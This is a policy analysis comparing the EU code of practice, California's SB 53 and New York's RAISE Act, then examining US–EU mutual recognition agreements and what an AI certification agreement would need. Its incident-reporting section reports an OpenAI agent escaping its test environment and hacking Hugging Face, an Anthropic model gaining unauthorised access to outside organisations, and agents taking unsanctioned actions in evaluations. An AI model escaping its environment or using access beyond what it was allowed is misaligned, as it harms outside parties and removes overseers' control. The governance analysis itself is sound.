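All three sets of rules rely on a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it will find and reduce the most serious risks. California lists ten topics for the framework, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law.

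The EU code has stricter substantive requirements than the California and New York laws. Signatories have to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and agree to go ahead with a model only if it stays within that level. Neither state has a similar condition for releasing a model.

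| | EU safety chapter | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Public, with some redactions | Public, with some redactions |
| Risk assessment | Four named risks, with a report to the AI Office on each model | Catastrophic risks, with a public summary for each new model | Same as California |
| Risks from internal use | Part of the overall assessment | Summary to the state every three months | Same as California |
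| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | The developer discloses how far it used outsiders | Same as California |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

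The public learns more from the Californian documents, while the European authority should learn more from the confidential ones. Publication helps somewhat with enforcement, because outsiders can compare a company's promises with its behaviour.

The written rules on outside evaluation differ greatly between the EU code and California. Signatories of the code must let qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In California, a developer that used no outside evaluators complies by disclosing that. The state has since taken a small step towards outside checks. SB 813, a law of September 2026, sets requirements for the expertise and independence of organisations that assess AI, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety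 Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. A second law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. But SB 813 is voluntary, so a developer can still choose not to hire any of these organisations.

The penalties differ even more. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million, but California could seek at most $1 million per violation.

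### A reporting gap that two states share

California requires reports of four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

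A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports these details, citing Euronews. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack. The law's definitions exclude the hack if nobody was injured and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, unless the agent deceived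 OpenAI in the way the fourth item describes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls the narrow coverage a mistake.

The New York State Senate's published text uses the same four definitions, so New York adopted the same gap a few months before the hack revealed it. The EU code differs from the New York text.

| Incident | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies its weights to an outside server and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report, unless the deception rule applies | No report, unless the deception rule applies |
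| A model irreversibly disrupts a power grid, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries | 2 days | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| A developer loses control of a model and one person dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act about the Hugging Face hack, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

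Even the combined rules have gaps. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found no duty to report near misses, and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count on their own. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), who cite this comparison in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, also report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten evaluation runs, so near misses may not be rare.

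Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that, after the hack, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The company had opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI had an obvious reason to sound cooperative, but a wider definition would still be useful. New York would have to change its own definition separately, because its law does not refer to California's.

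### How New York moved towards California

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after securing an agreement to amend it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the original and amended versions of New York's law. The original required a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer complied, with a redacted report for the public. It also banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators removed both provisions, along with the protection for employees who report safety concerns, which California's law includes. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million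 to $1 million and $3 million.

This is fairly clear evidence of downward convergence, although no developer had yet done one of the audits that are no longer required. The audits might have been a modest safeguard, because the auditor would have checked whether the developer followed the law and its own protocol, and a weak protocol is easy to follow. Losing the ban on risky releases matters more. Developers that signed the EU code have accepted something similar, but New York cannot enforce that promise.

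New York also adopted some safety requirements from California. Large developers must now publish risk summaries with new models and send the state regular summaries about internal use. The threshold for the gravest harm fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further rules. The office could use that power to restore some of the provisions New York dropped without another vote in the legislature.

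### When compliance elsewhere counts

The AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. However, following the code does not give a developer the presumption of conformity that a firm gets from EN 18286.

Schwab and colleagues stress this difference and note that no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet. They add that the Commission, in its Omnibus proposal, removed its own power to make a code generally binding because codes "have limited legal effect". Signing still has practical advantages, since the Commission considers commitments under the code when it sets fines and has said that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

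A developer that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has to show by other adequate means that it complies. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it.

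California's SB 53 contains a deemed compliance clause for incident reports. It works as follows:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services, Cal OES, designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
2. The developer declares to Cal OES that it will follow the federal document instead.
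3. As long as the developer follows it, California treats it as having met the state's reporting duty.
4. If the developer breaks the federal requirements, it also violates SB 53.

The clause includes guidance, so a federal document with no legal force of its own could become binding on a developer that opts in. The clause does not replace the developer's safety framework or the public report on a new model.

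New York has almost the same clause, but a developer must send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California has no such condition, and the federal rule need not require a report to the state. Suppose a federal agency asked for incident reports within ten days. California could accept this rule as stricter than its own 15-day deadline, and then receive no reports. It would also have difficulty knowing whether a developer had missed the federal deadline. New York would probably reject the rule because ten days is much longer than its 72-hour deadline.

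California does not seem to have designated any federal document. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers to the state's own reporting portal and mentions no alternative. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that California could designate, and the bills that would override state laws might make the clause pointless. Neither state accepts a report made to the EU or the other state in place of its own. A serious incident could therefore require three reports with different deadlines, even though the developer would investigate it only once.

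A smaller recognition clause is probably more useful at present. California and New York both accept the required information about a new model as part of a larger document, such as the system card that developers often publish at release. Developers therefore don't need to publish a second document, but the clause doesn't reduce their testing.

### One safety framework or several

Frontier developers had written safety frameworks before any of these laws applied. Anthropic, for example, has had its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. In December 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law. Anthropic therefore separated its legal obligations from its voluntary commitments, rather than writing a document for each jurisdiction.

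SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the legal framework, because breaking a promise made there can lead to a fine. Leaving them out offers only partial protection, because SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI may have violated California's SB 53 by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI is in difficulty partly because it promised more than it delivered. A competitor that promised less might have complied without doing more testing than OpenAI did.

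Harmful manipulation is probably the clearest example of a risk that only one set of rules requires developers to assess. The EU code includes it, but neither state's definition of catastrophic risk does. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the code appeared, but as a signatory it must still assess manipulation for the EU. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Given the timing, the code may have had some influence, but Google attributed the addition to its own research.

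Other duties also come from only some of the rules:

- Only the EU code requires outside evaluators, subject to its exceptions.
- Only California requires an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns, with monthly updates to the person who raised one.
- Only New York requires a disclosure statement about the company's owners, and a share of the regulator's costs.
- California and New York require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months.

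Some EU requirements may change developers' behaviour everywhere. A developer that tests a model for manipulation before releasing it in Europe will normally have the results before its American release. A paper by Iradukunda that Schwab and colleagues discuss takes this view, arguing that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that a different model for each market would cost too much. Another, by Christoph, argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving its European customers fuller documents.

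Each argument is plausible for different tasks. A safeguard added to a model is likely to reach American users too, since removing it for them takes extra work, but a developer can easily share a document with EU regulators alone. Anthropic's compliance framework is consistent with either argument, because it describes one set of practices for several laws without specifying which practices the company would drop if one of those laws no longer applied.

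### Who signed the EU code

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions overreach and the other parts harmful to innovation. These stated reasons are unusually good evidence of why the companies made their choices.

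It is still a stretch to call this forum shopping, because Meta has to comply with the Act whether or not it signs, and the same AI Office judges its compliance either way. Meta chose another way of proving compliance, perhaps hoping to do less. A lenient reading of "adequate means" would make refusing to sign more attractive, so the incentive to sign depends heavily on how closely the AI Office examines non-signatories. xAI's case is even weaker evidence of shopping for lax safety rules, because safety was the one part it accepted.

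A developer that wants to avoid the EU's rules altogether has to keep its model off the European market. Meta did this in 2024 with a version of its Llama model that could process images, and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. Withholding a model comes closer to forum shopping, but the company loses its European users.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies.

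By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The two companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape a test environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The text supports both sides, since Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development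 as well as its use. If the Article 2 exclusion applies, a developer could have its most dangerous accidents before the law takes effect for that model, which would be a serious gap.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which include how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It depends on the companies for the answers. In an open letter, researchers and campaigners pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to use its stronger powers where necessary, including evaluating models itself, imposing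 fines and removing models from the market.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident that the state announced in August. In mid-November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A state can bring such claims under general law, so an incident that falls outside SB 53's reporting duty can still lead to a lawsuit. The reporting duty would have served the different purpose of informing the state quickly.

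The first official summary of California's incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will be anonymous and aggregated. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, the summary may contain very little, and an empty one would not show that the year was safe.

### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

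Schwab and colleagues studied how places without a frontier developer of their own govern general-purpose AI. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills from the EU and 19 countries and territories, as they stood on 30 July 2026. The sample includes Britain, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, but not the United States or China. They chose jurisdictions from a range of regions and income levels, partly based on which languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from the sample.

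Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions reviewed have provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, 136 in total. Of these, 90 allow or require self-assessment and 30 allow or require assessment by an independent third party, with some offering both. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those require the company that built the model to evaluate it: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and a provision in South Korea's AI law.

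Few provisions mention the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk. Two mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for instance by helping a novice make a pathogen. Four mention testing whether people can stop or override a system.

These numbers measure how often a subject appears in official texts. Schwab and colleagues generally counted one provision for each section of a document, so the counts depend on how officials divided their documents. Three of the four provisions on stopping a system come from one framework for government agencies in New South Wales. If its drafters had put the same tests in one section, the total would have been two.

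The numbers also weight all provisions equally, although some reach much further than others. One of the two provisions on uplift testing is in the EU code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. That provision may affect more frontier models than dozens of provisions in national strategies. The other describes the approach of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers.

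The study records what the texts require rather than what anyone does, and it excludes companies' voluntary commitments. It therefore can't show that uplift tests are rare in practice, and several large developers have published results from them. A mention of self-assessment also doesn't show that the assessment is poor. A developer knows its model best and may test it thoroughly, although it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

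The counts are better evidence of what governments could demand if developers stopped testing voluntarily. Outside the EU, the study found no binding rule that specifically requires model developers to test for uplift or to test whether people can stop the system. Even in the EU, uplift testing appears in the voluntary code, while Article 55 requires evaluation in more general terms. A government that relies on another country's developers to run these tests usually has no law of its own that would require them if the developers stopped.

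## US–EU agreements on product testing and aircraft certification

A government that cannot test a product itself can agree to rely on another government's assessors. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998, covering six kinds of product, but only two parts of it have worked throughout. The reasons are relevant to the AI Act, which allows for agreements of the same type.

### Accepting rules and accepting tests

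In the 1970s a German company wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20% alcohol. German law required at least 25% in fruit liqueurs, so the authorities refused. Germany argued in court that weak drinks would get people used to alcohol and that buyers might feel cheated. The EU's Court of Justice rejected both arguments in 1979. It held that a label stating the alcohol content would protect buyers well enough, and that without a better reason Germany had to admit a drink lawfully made and sold in France.

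This is mutual recognition of rules, because the German alcohol minimum no longer applied to the French liqueur. Accepting French tests but keeping the minimum would have achieved much less, because a French laboratory that measured 18% alcohol would have had to certify that the liqueur broke German law.

A country that accepts another's rules also accepts its level of protection, and few countries have done this. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually close economic ties and some shared institutions. Agreements to accept another country's test results are far more common, with more than 130 worldwide.

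### How the 1998 agreement was meant to work

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the EU and the United States is about tests, and Article 4 rules out any general acceptance of the other side's standards. It sets out roughly this procedure:

1. An authority on the exporting side chooses an assessor, such as a laboratory, and proposes it to the other side.
2. The other side has 60 days to confirm or oppose the choice. To oppose it, it needs documented evidence that the assessor is incompetent or breaks the requirements.
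3. Once both sides have listed the assessor, it checks products against the importing side's rules, and the importing side accepts the results.
4. The authority that chose the assessor audits it regularly.

Either side can challenge a listed assessor. If the joint committees cannot settle the dispute within about three weeks, the challenger can have the assessor suspended, even if the assessor's own government objects. Regulators can still recall or ban any product they consider unsafe, provided they inform the other side within 15 days.

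These are generous protections for the importing side. The agreement also gave each sector a transition period for regulators to build confidence in one another before they had to accept anything.

### What happened to the six annexes

Each kind of product has its own annex.

| Annex | What each side would accept | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Tests and certificates for phones, radios and similar products | Still in use |
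| Electromagnetic compatibility | Tests of whether a device disturbs other devices, or they disturb it | Still in use |
| Electrical safety | Tests for hazards such as shock and fire | Never worked; the EU suspended it in 2003 |
| Recreational craft | Assessments of boats | Out of operation since 2006 |
| Medical devices | Reports on makers' quality systems and some product evaluations | Never worked |
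| Drug manufacturing | Reports of factory inspections | Stalled, then revived between 2017 and 2019 |

Pelkmans and de Brito's *Transatlantic MRAs* (2015) estimates that the working parts covered about a fifth of the export flows at the time, far less than business and political leaders had expected.

NIST's *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements* describes how the telecoms and compatibility annexes work. An American assessor that wants to certify radio equipment for Europe applies to NIST, which checks it and nominates it to the European Commission. If the Commission agrees, the assessor becomes a notified body and NIST continues to monitor it. European laboratories can likewise apply for recognition by the US telecoms regulator. In November 2024, the Joint Committee (2024) was still deciding which assessors to list for electromagnetic compatibility.

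NIST also has to keep up with changes in EU law so that American assessors don't certify products against outdated rules. It wrote a checklist for the EU's common charger rules in 2024 and another for cybersecurity in 2025.

These annexes probably succeeded in part because the tests are easy to reproduce. For example, two competent laboratories checking whether a device emits more radio noise than the limit should get nearly the same reading. Correia de Brito and colleagues add that telecoms and electronics firms have strong reasons to cooperate, because their products have to work together and uncertainty about testing is expensive when the parts come from several countries.

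The annex on boats mainly helped American builders, who could have a local assessor check their boats against EU rules. European builders gained little, because the United States lets builders certify their own boats. The annex stopped operating at about the time the EU began applying limits on exhaust and noise from boats, which may be part of the reason.

The medical devices annex was more ambitious, covering inspection reports on quality systems and certain product evaluations (Federal Register, 1998). It was still in its transition period in late 2002, four years after the agreement took effect, according to a joint report by FDA, NIST and CEC (the European Commission). Regulators eventually found other ways to cooperate, including the single audit programme for device makers, in which the EU is only an observer.

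### Why the electrical safety annex failed

In the EU, the manufacturer of an ordinary electrical product can itself declare the product safe, and authorities look for dangerous products after they go on sale. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires an independent laboratory to approve most electrical equipment for workplaces. American manufacturers could therefore avoid outside testing in Europe without an agreement, but European manufacturers had a lot to gain from one.

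The annex allowed a European government to assess one of its own laboratories under OSHA's procedures and send OSHA the file. OSHA then had to decide whether to recognise the laboratory, and it would not rely on the Europeans' on-site assessments. The Council of the European Union suspended the annex on the EU side in its *Decision of 21 January 2003*, accusing the United States of failing to meet its obligations.

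OSHA had some reason to be careful. It reviews every laboratory on site before recognising it, audits it again each year, and has to answer for injured workers. The trade negotiators had promised more trust than OSHA had. Pelkmans and de Brito conclude that domestic regulators must be satisfied, during negotiations and afterwards, that an agreement will not weaken their protection of the public.

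In 2007 the European Commission asked OSHA to go further and accept manufacturers' own declarations of conformity for low-risk electrical products. OSHA asked the public 45 questions about the idea, received 74 comments, and refused. It explained why in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (Federal Register, 2010).

OSHA's statistical argument was weak. In 2005, equipment-related electrical injuries that kept people off work for at least three days occurred at a rate of 0.46 per 100,000 private-sector workers in the United States, compared with at least 0.87 for a similar category in the EU. OSHA acknowledged that the two sides collected their data differently, that the categories might not match, and that neither figure measured injuries from noncompliant products. The figures therefore cannot refute the Commission's argument that accidents seldom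 come from faulty products and usually come from live wires and neglect.

OSHA's argument about enforcement was much better. European authorities can recall, ban or confiscate a dangerous product, and they need these powers because no independent body has to test it before it goes on sale. OSHA believed it lacked the legal authority and resources for many of these measures. Even if the European system worked well in Europe, accepting manufacturers' declarations in the US would have taken the independent test away from American workers without giving them Europe's checks on products already on sale.

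Orgalim (2023), a European industry association, reported that OSHA still recognised only 3 of the roughly 160 EU notified bodies for machinery as test laboratories. Firms can often avoid the problem by paying an international testing company already recognised on the other side. Pelkmans and de Brito found that such alternatives are often cheaper and faster than the formal route, which reduces demand for an agreement.

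### How regulators revived the drug inspection annex

The drug annex also stalled over trust. The original version gave the FDA three years to judge whether each EU country's inspectorate was equivalent to its own, and the FDA did not finish. For more than a decade, American and European inspectors kept visiting many of the same factories.

In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign regulators' inspections if it found those regulators able to conduct inspections that met American requirements. This test was more practical than asking whether two inspectorates were equivalent, since they could organise their work differently and still find the same problems.

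From 2014, the FDA and European regulators audited each other. EU member states already had a programme for auditing one another's inspectorates, and FDA staff joined these audits as observers. This let them see how an inspectorate trained its staff and handled conflicts of interest, and how its inspectors behaved inside a factory. The FDA then judged each country separately, while European officials assessed the FDA.

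In 2017 the EU accepted the FDA's inspections of medicine factories. By that November the FDA had recognised eight European inspectorates, including those of France, Italy and Spain. It recognised the last of the 28 member states' inspectorates, Slovakia's, in July 2019. European importers could then stop retesting batches of many medicines that American manufacturers had already tested. Some products, including vaccines, stayed outside the arrangement at first, and both sides kept the right to inspect a factory themselves.

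The revival therefore took about five years of mutual auditing among inspectorates that had decades of experience. How much it benefits patients depends partly on how the regulators used the time they saved. For example, the FDA could send an inspector who no longer has to visit a well-run Irish factory to one that nobody has inspected for years.

### What the agreements do to trade

A second test is a fixed cost, so it matters most to firms that sell little abroad. Suppose a Dutch manufacturer expects to sell 1,000 baby monitors in the United States at a profit of €30 each before testing costs. If a separate American test costs €40,000, the firm will not export. If a Dutch laboratory can test for both markets for an extra €10,000, the firm will export and earn €20,000. A competitor in a country without an agreement must still pay €40,000 to enter the American market, where it would now also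 compete with the Dutch firm.

Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, studied both effects. They recorded, industry by industry, which countries had adopted common standards and which had agreed to accept each other's tests, then compared trade between countries with and without such agreements, allowing for other influences. Agreements to accept tests generally increased trade, including with outsiders. But agreements with restrictive rules of origin, which limited the benefits to products made in the member countries, increased trade among members at the expense of excluded countries.

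Chen and Mattoo found that common standards were riskier for excluded countries because they could reduce those countries' exports, especially where a market had made its standards stricter. A country that cannot join an agreement may therefore prefer that its neighbours keep separate rules and recognise each other's tests.

In *Trade Effects of Regional Standards Liberalization*, Baller (2007) studied telecoms equipment and medical devices, and looked separately at whether a country exported at all and how much it exported. Agreements to accept each other's tests increased both among the partners, as the baby monitor example would suggest.

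Both studies have the usual difficulty that governments tend to sign agreements with countries they already expect to trade with more. It is also much easier to find out when an agreement was signed than whether anyone uses it. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that public reporting on use is rare. A researcher who relied on signatures would count the electrical safety annex as a working agreement. Neither study measured whether product safety changed.

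### What Europe accepted on the Boeing 737 MAX

A separate agreement, in force since 2011, covers aircraft. The authority in the maker's home territory certifies a new aircraft, and the other side validates that certificate. When validating a US aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on features that are new or unusual, or for which European rules differ. For the rest, it largely accepts the findings of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

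The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated the certificate within weeks. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, and it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. On that assumption, the hazard was low enough for MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

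The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, and some of its staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become. The agency also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

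EASA was therefore relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. A European official would not have known from the FAA's approval which parts the FAA had examined closely. EASA had looked at the controls for adjusting the tail, a related part of the design, and accepted them on condition that training explained their peculiarities, but it did not give MCAS the same attention.

Mutual recognition did not cause the flaw. European regulators might have missed it even in a full review if the documents described the weaker version. But a second team that asked what would happen if the sensor failed would have had a reasonable chance of finding it.

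After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, EASA stopped relying on the FAA for this aircraft. In April 2019 it told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and conduct its own broader review. It also wanted to be satisfied that both accidents were sufficiently understood and that pilots were adequately trained. Its engineers examined much more of the flight control system than MCAS, studied how crews would react to several warnings at once, and conducted their own test flights.

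The FAA allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021. EASA added some conditions of its own, such as letting pilots switch off a distracting stall warning once they knew it was false and temporarily banning certain precision landings. Boeing also agreed to develop another source of the data that the faulty sensors had supplied. EASA has since become more involved in validating American designs.

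### The case for relying on others

Few authorities have the staff to check everything themselves. Suppose an aviation authority has 40 specialists and receives 20 foreign designs a year, each of which would take ten specialist-years to examine fully. It would need 200 specialists to examine them all. If it divides its people evenly, each design gets two specialist-years and probably a fairly shallow review. If it relies on the exporting authority for the 15 most familiar designs, it can spend eight specialist-years on each of the other five.

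Relying on other authorities may therefore make flying safer overall, even though it sometimes lets a flaw through. The drug regulators made the same argument for sending their inspectors to riskier factories. Relying on others also helps small countries, which could never assemble a full team for each subject.

The argument holds only if the importing authority knows which designs, and which parts of them, deserve attention. MCAS looked minor at first, then became dangerous through a change that some of the people evaluating it did not know about. An authority that relies on others must be told promptly of such changes, or its experts will examine the wrong things.

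### Article 39 and recital 127 of the AI Act

Under the rule for AI on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, an assessor established under the law of a non-EU country may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. The assessor must meet the requirements that apply to European notified bodies, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

Recital 127 in the Act's preamble links such agreements to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization and states that the Commission should pursue them (European Commission, *Recital 127*). A recital helps interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and this one sets no deadline.

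Under an Article 39 agreement, an American assessor would check an AI system against EU rules, as under the 1998 agreement. No Article 39 agreement appears to exist yet, and neither the EU nor the United States seems to have announced negotiations on one.

There may be little demand for a US–EU mutual recognition agreement on AI, because most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act check their own compliance. The main exceptions are biometric systems and AI in regulated products. Their makers can already hire a European notified body, although a shortage of qualified bodies would make American assessors more attractive.

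The EU would also get little in return, because the United States has no general federal certification for AI that would bring European assessors new business. In the electrical safety annex, by contrast, the benefits went mostly to Europeans, so the American regulator had little reason to make it work.

The 1998 agreement might provide a basis for mutual recognition of AI checks. The AI Act's original list of product laws included those on radio equipment, boats and medical devices, and the agreement has an annex for each of these products. An American body that already certifies radio equipment for Europe might want to check the AI in it as well. But the agreement predates the AI Act by a quarter of a century, so the two sides would probably have to extend the annex first.

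### What an AI agreement would need

In a hypothetical case, an American company sells face recognition to European football stadiums, which use it to spot banned fans, and an agreement allows a laboratory in Ohio to certify the system for the EU.

The laboratory would first need an agreed test. A radio laboratory has a set limit and a standard way to measure against it, but the European standards on accuracy, data and bias in AI are still drafts. Two laboratories could get quite different error rates for the same system if they used different photographs, lighting and groups of people. The photographs would also have to resemble the crowds in European stadiums, so a test the company ran for American customers might be of limited use.

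The market surveillance authorities in EU member states, which would have to act on the certificate, would also need to trust the laboratory. NIST vouches for American telecoms assessors and could perhaps do the same for AI assessors, but the EU authorities would have to be willing to rely on NIST's judgment. The OSHA dispute suggests consulting them before anyone signs an agreement. The drug inspectors' experience suggests that European officials should watch the Ohio laboratory at work, and that American officials should watch a European one. Five years may be optimistic for AI, because the drug inspectorates were already well established and AI assessors have hardly begun.

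Later changes to the system could undermine the certificate, as they did with MCAS. Suppose the laboratory finds that the system wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 innocent fans. In a crowd of 50,000, stewards would stop about 5 people by mistake. The company then makes the system more sensitive to catch more banned fans, and the error rate rises to 1 in 1,000. Stewards would now stop about 50 innocent people at each match. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change, but the company might regard this as a routine adjustment. An agreement should require the company to report such changes to the laboratory, and the laboratory to forward the reports to the European authority.

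European authorities would also need access to the evidence behind the certificate, including which tests the laboratory ran and which results it accepted from the company. Otherwise they could repeat EASA's mistake of relying on an approval without knowing who had done the checking. They should keep the power to withdraw the system from sale, which the 1998 agreement preserved for regulators in every sector.

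These conditions favour starting with a narrow subject that laboratories can measure well. Faveri and colleagues propose a plan for standards bodies whose third phase would make certification and assurance "the unifying layer" of AI governance. The 1998 agreement gives some reason for caution, because its annexes on electrical safety and drug manufacturing stalled over whether American regulators could rely on their European counterparts.

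### What the 2026 country comparison measures

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* is a November 2026 comparison of 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France and Germany. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the project for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. One of the 22 indicators scores mutual recognition of certification together with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement capacity. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) reached the top two of its five tiers.

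The indicator combines six yes-or-no questions, and only one is about recognising certificates. That question is whether the country's accreditation body has signed an arrangement under the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) or the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). In these arrangements, accreditation bodies accept one another's judgement of which certifiers and laboratories are competent. The arrangements cover many subjects, so the answer can be yes even if none of the country's assessors has examined an AI system. The arrangements also do not oblige a government to accept a foreign certificate as proof that a product complies with that government's law.

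The other questions concern cooperation between regulators, cross-border complaints, joint investigations, rulings against foreign providers, and market access. The scoring depends mostly on these.

| Country | Tier |
|---|---|
| Answers yes to all six questions | S, the highest |
| Has joint investigations, rulings against foreign providers and a complaints channel, but no recognition arrangement | A, the second highest |
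| Has signed a recognition arrangement and has nothing else | D, the lowest |

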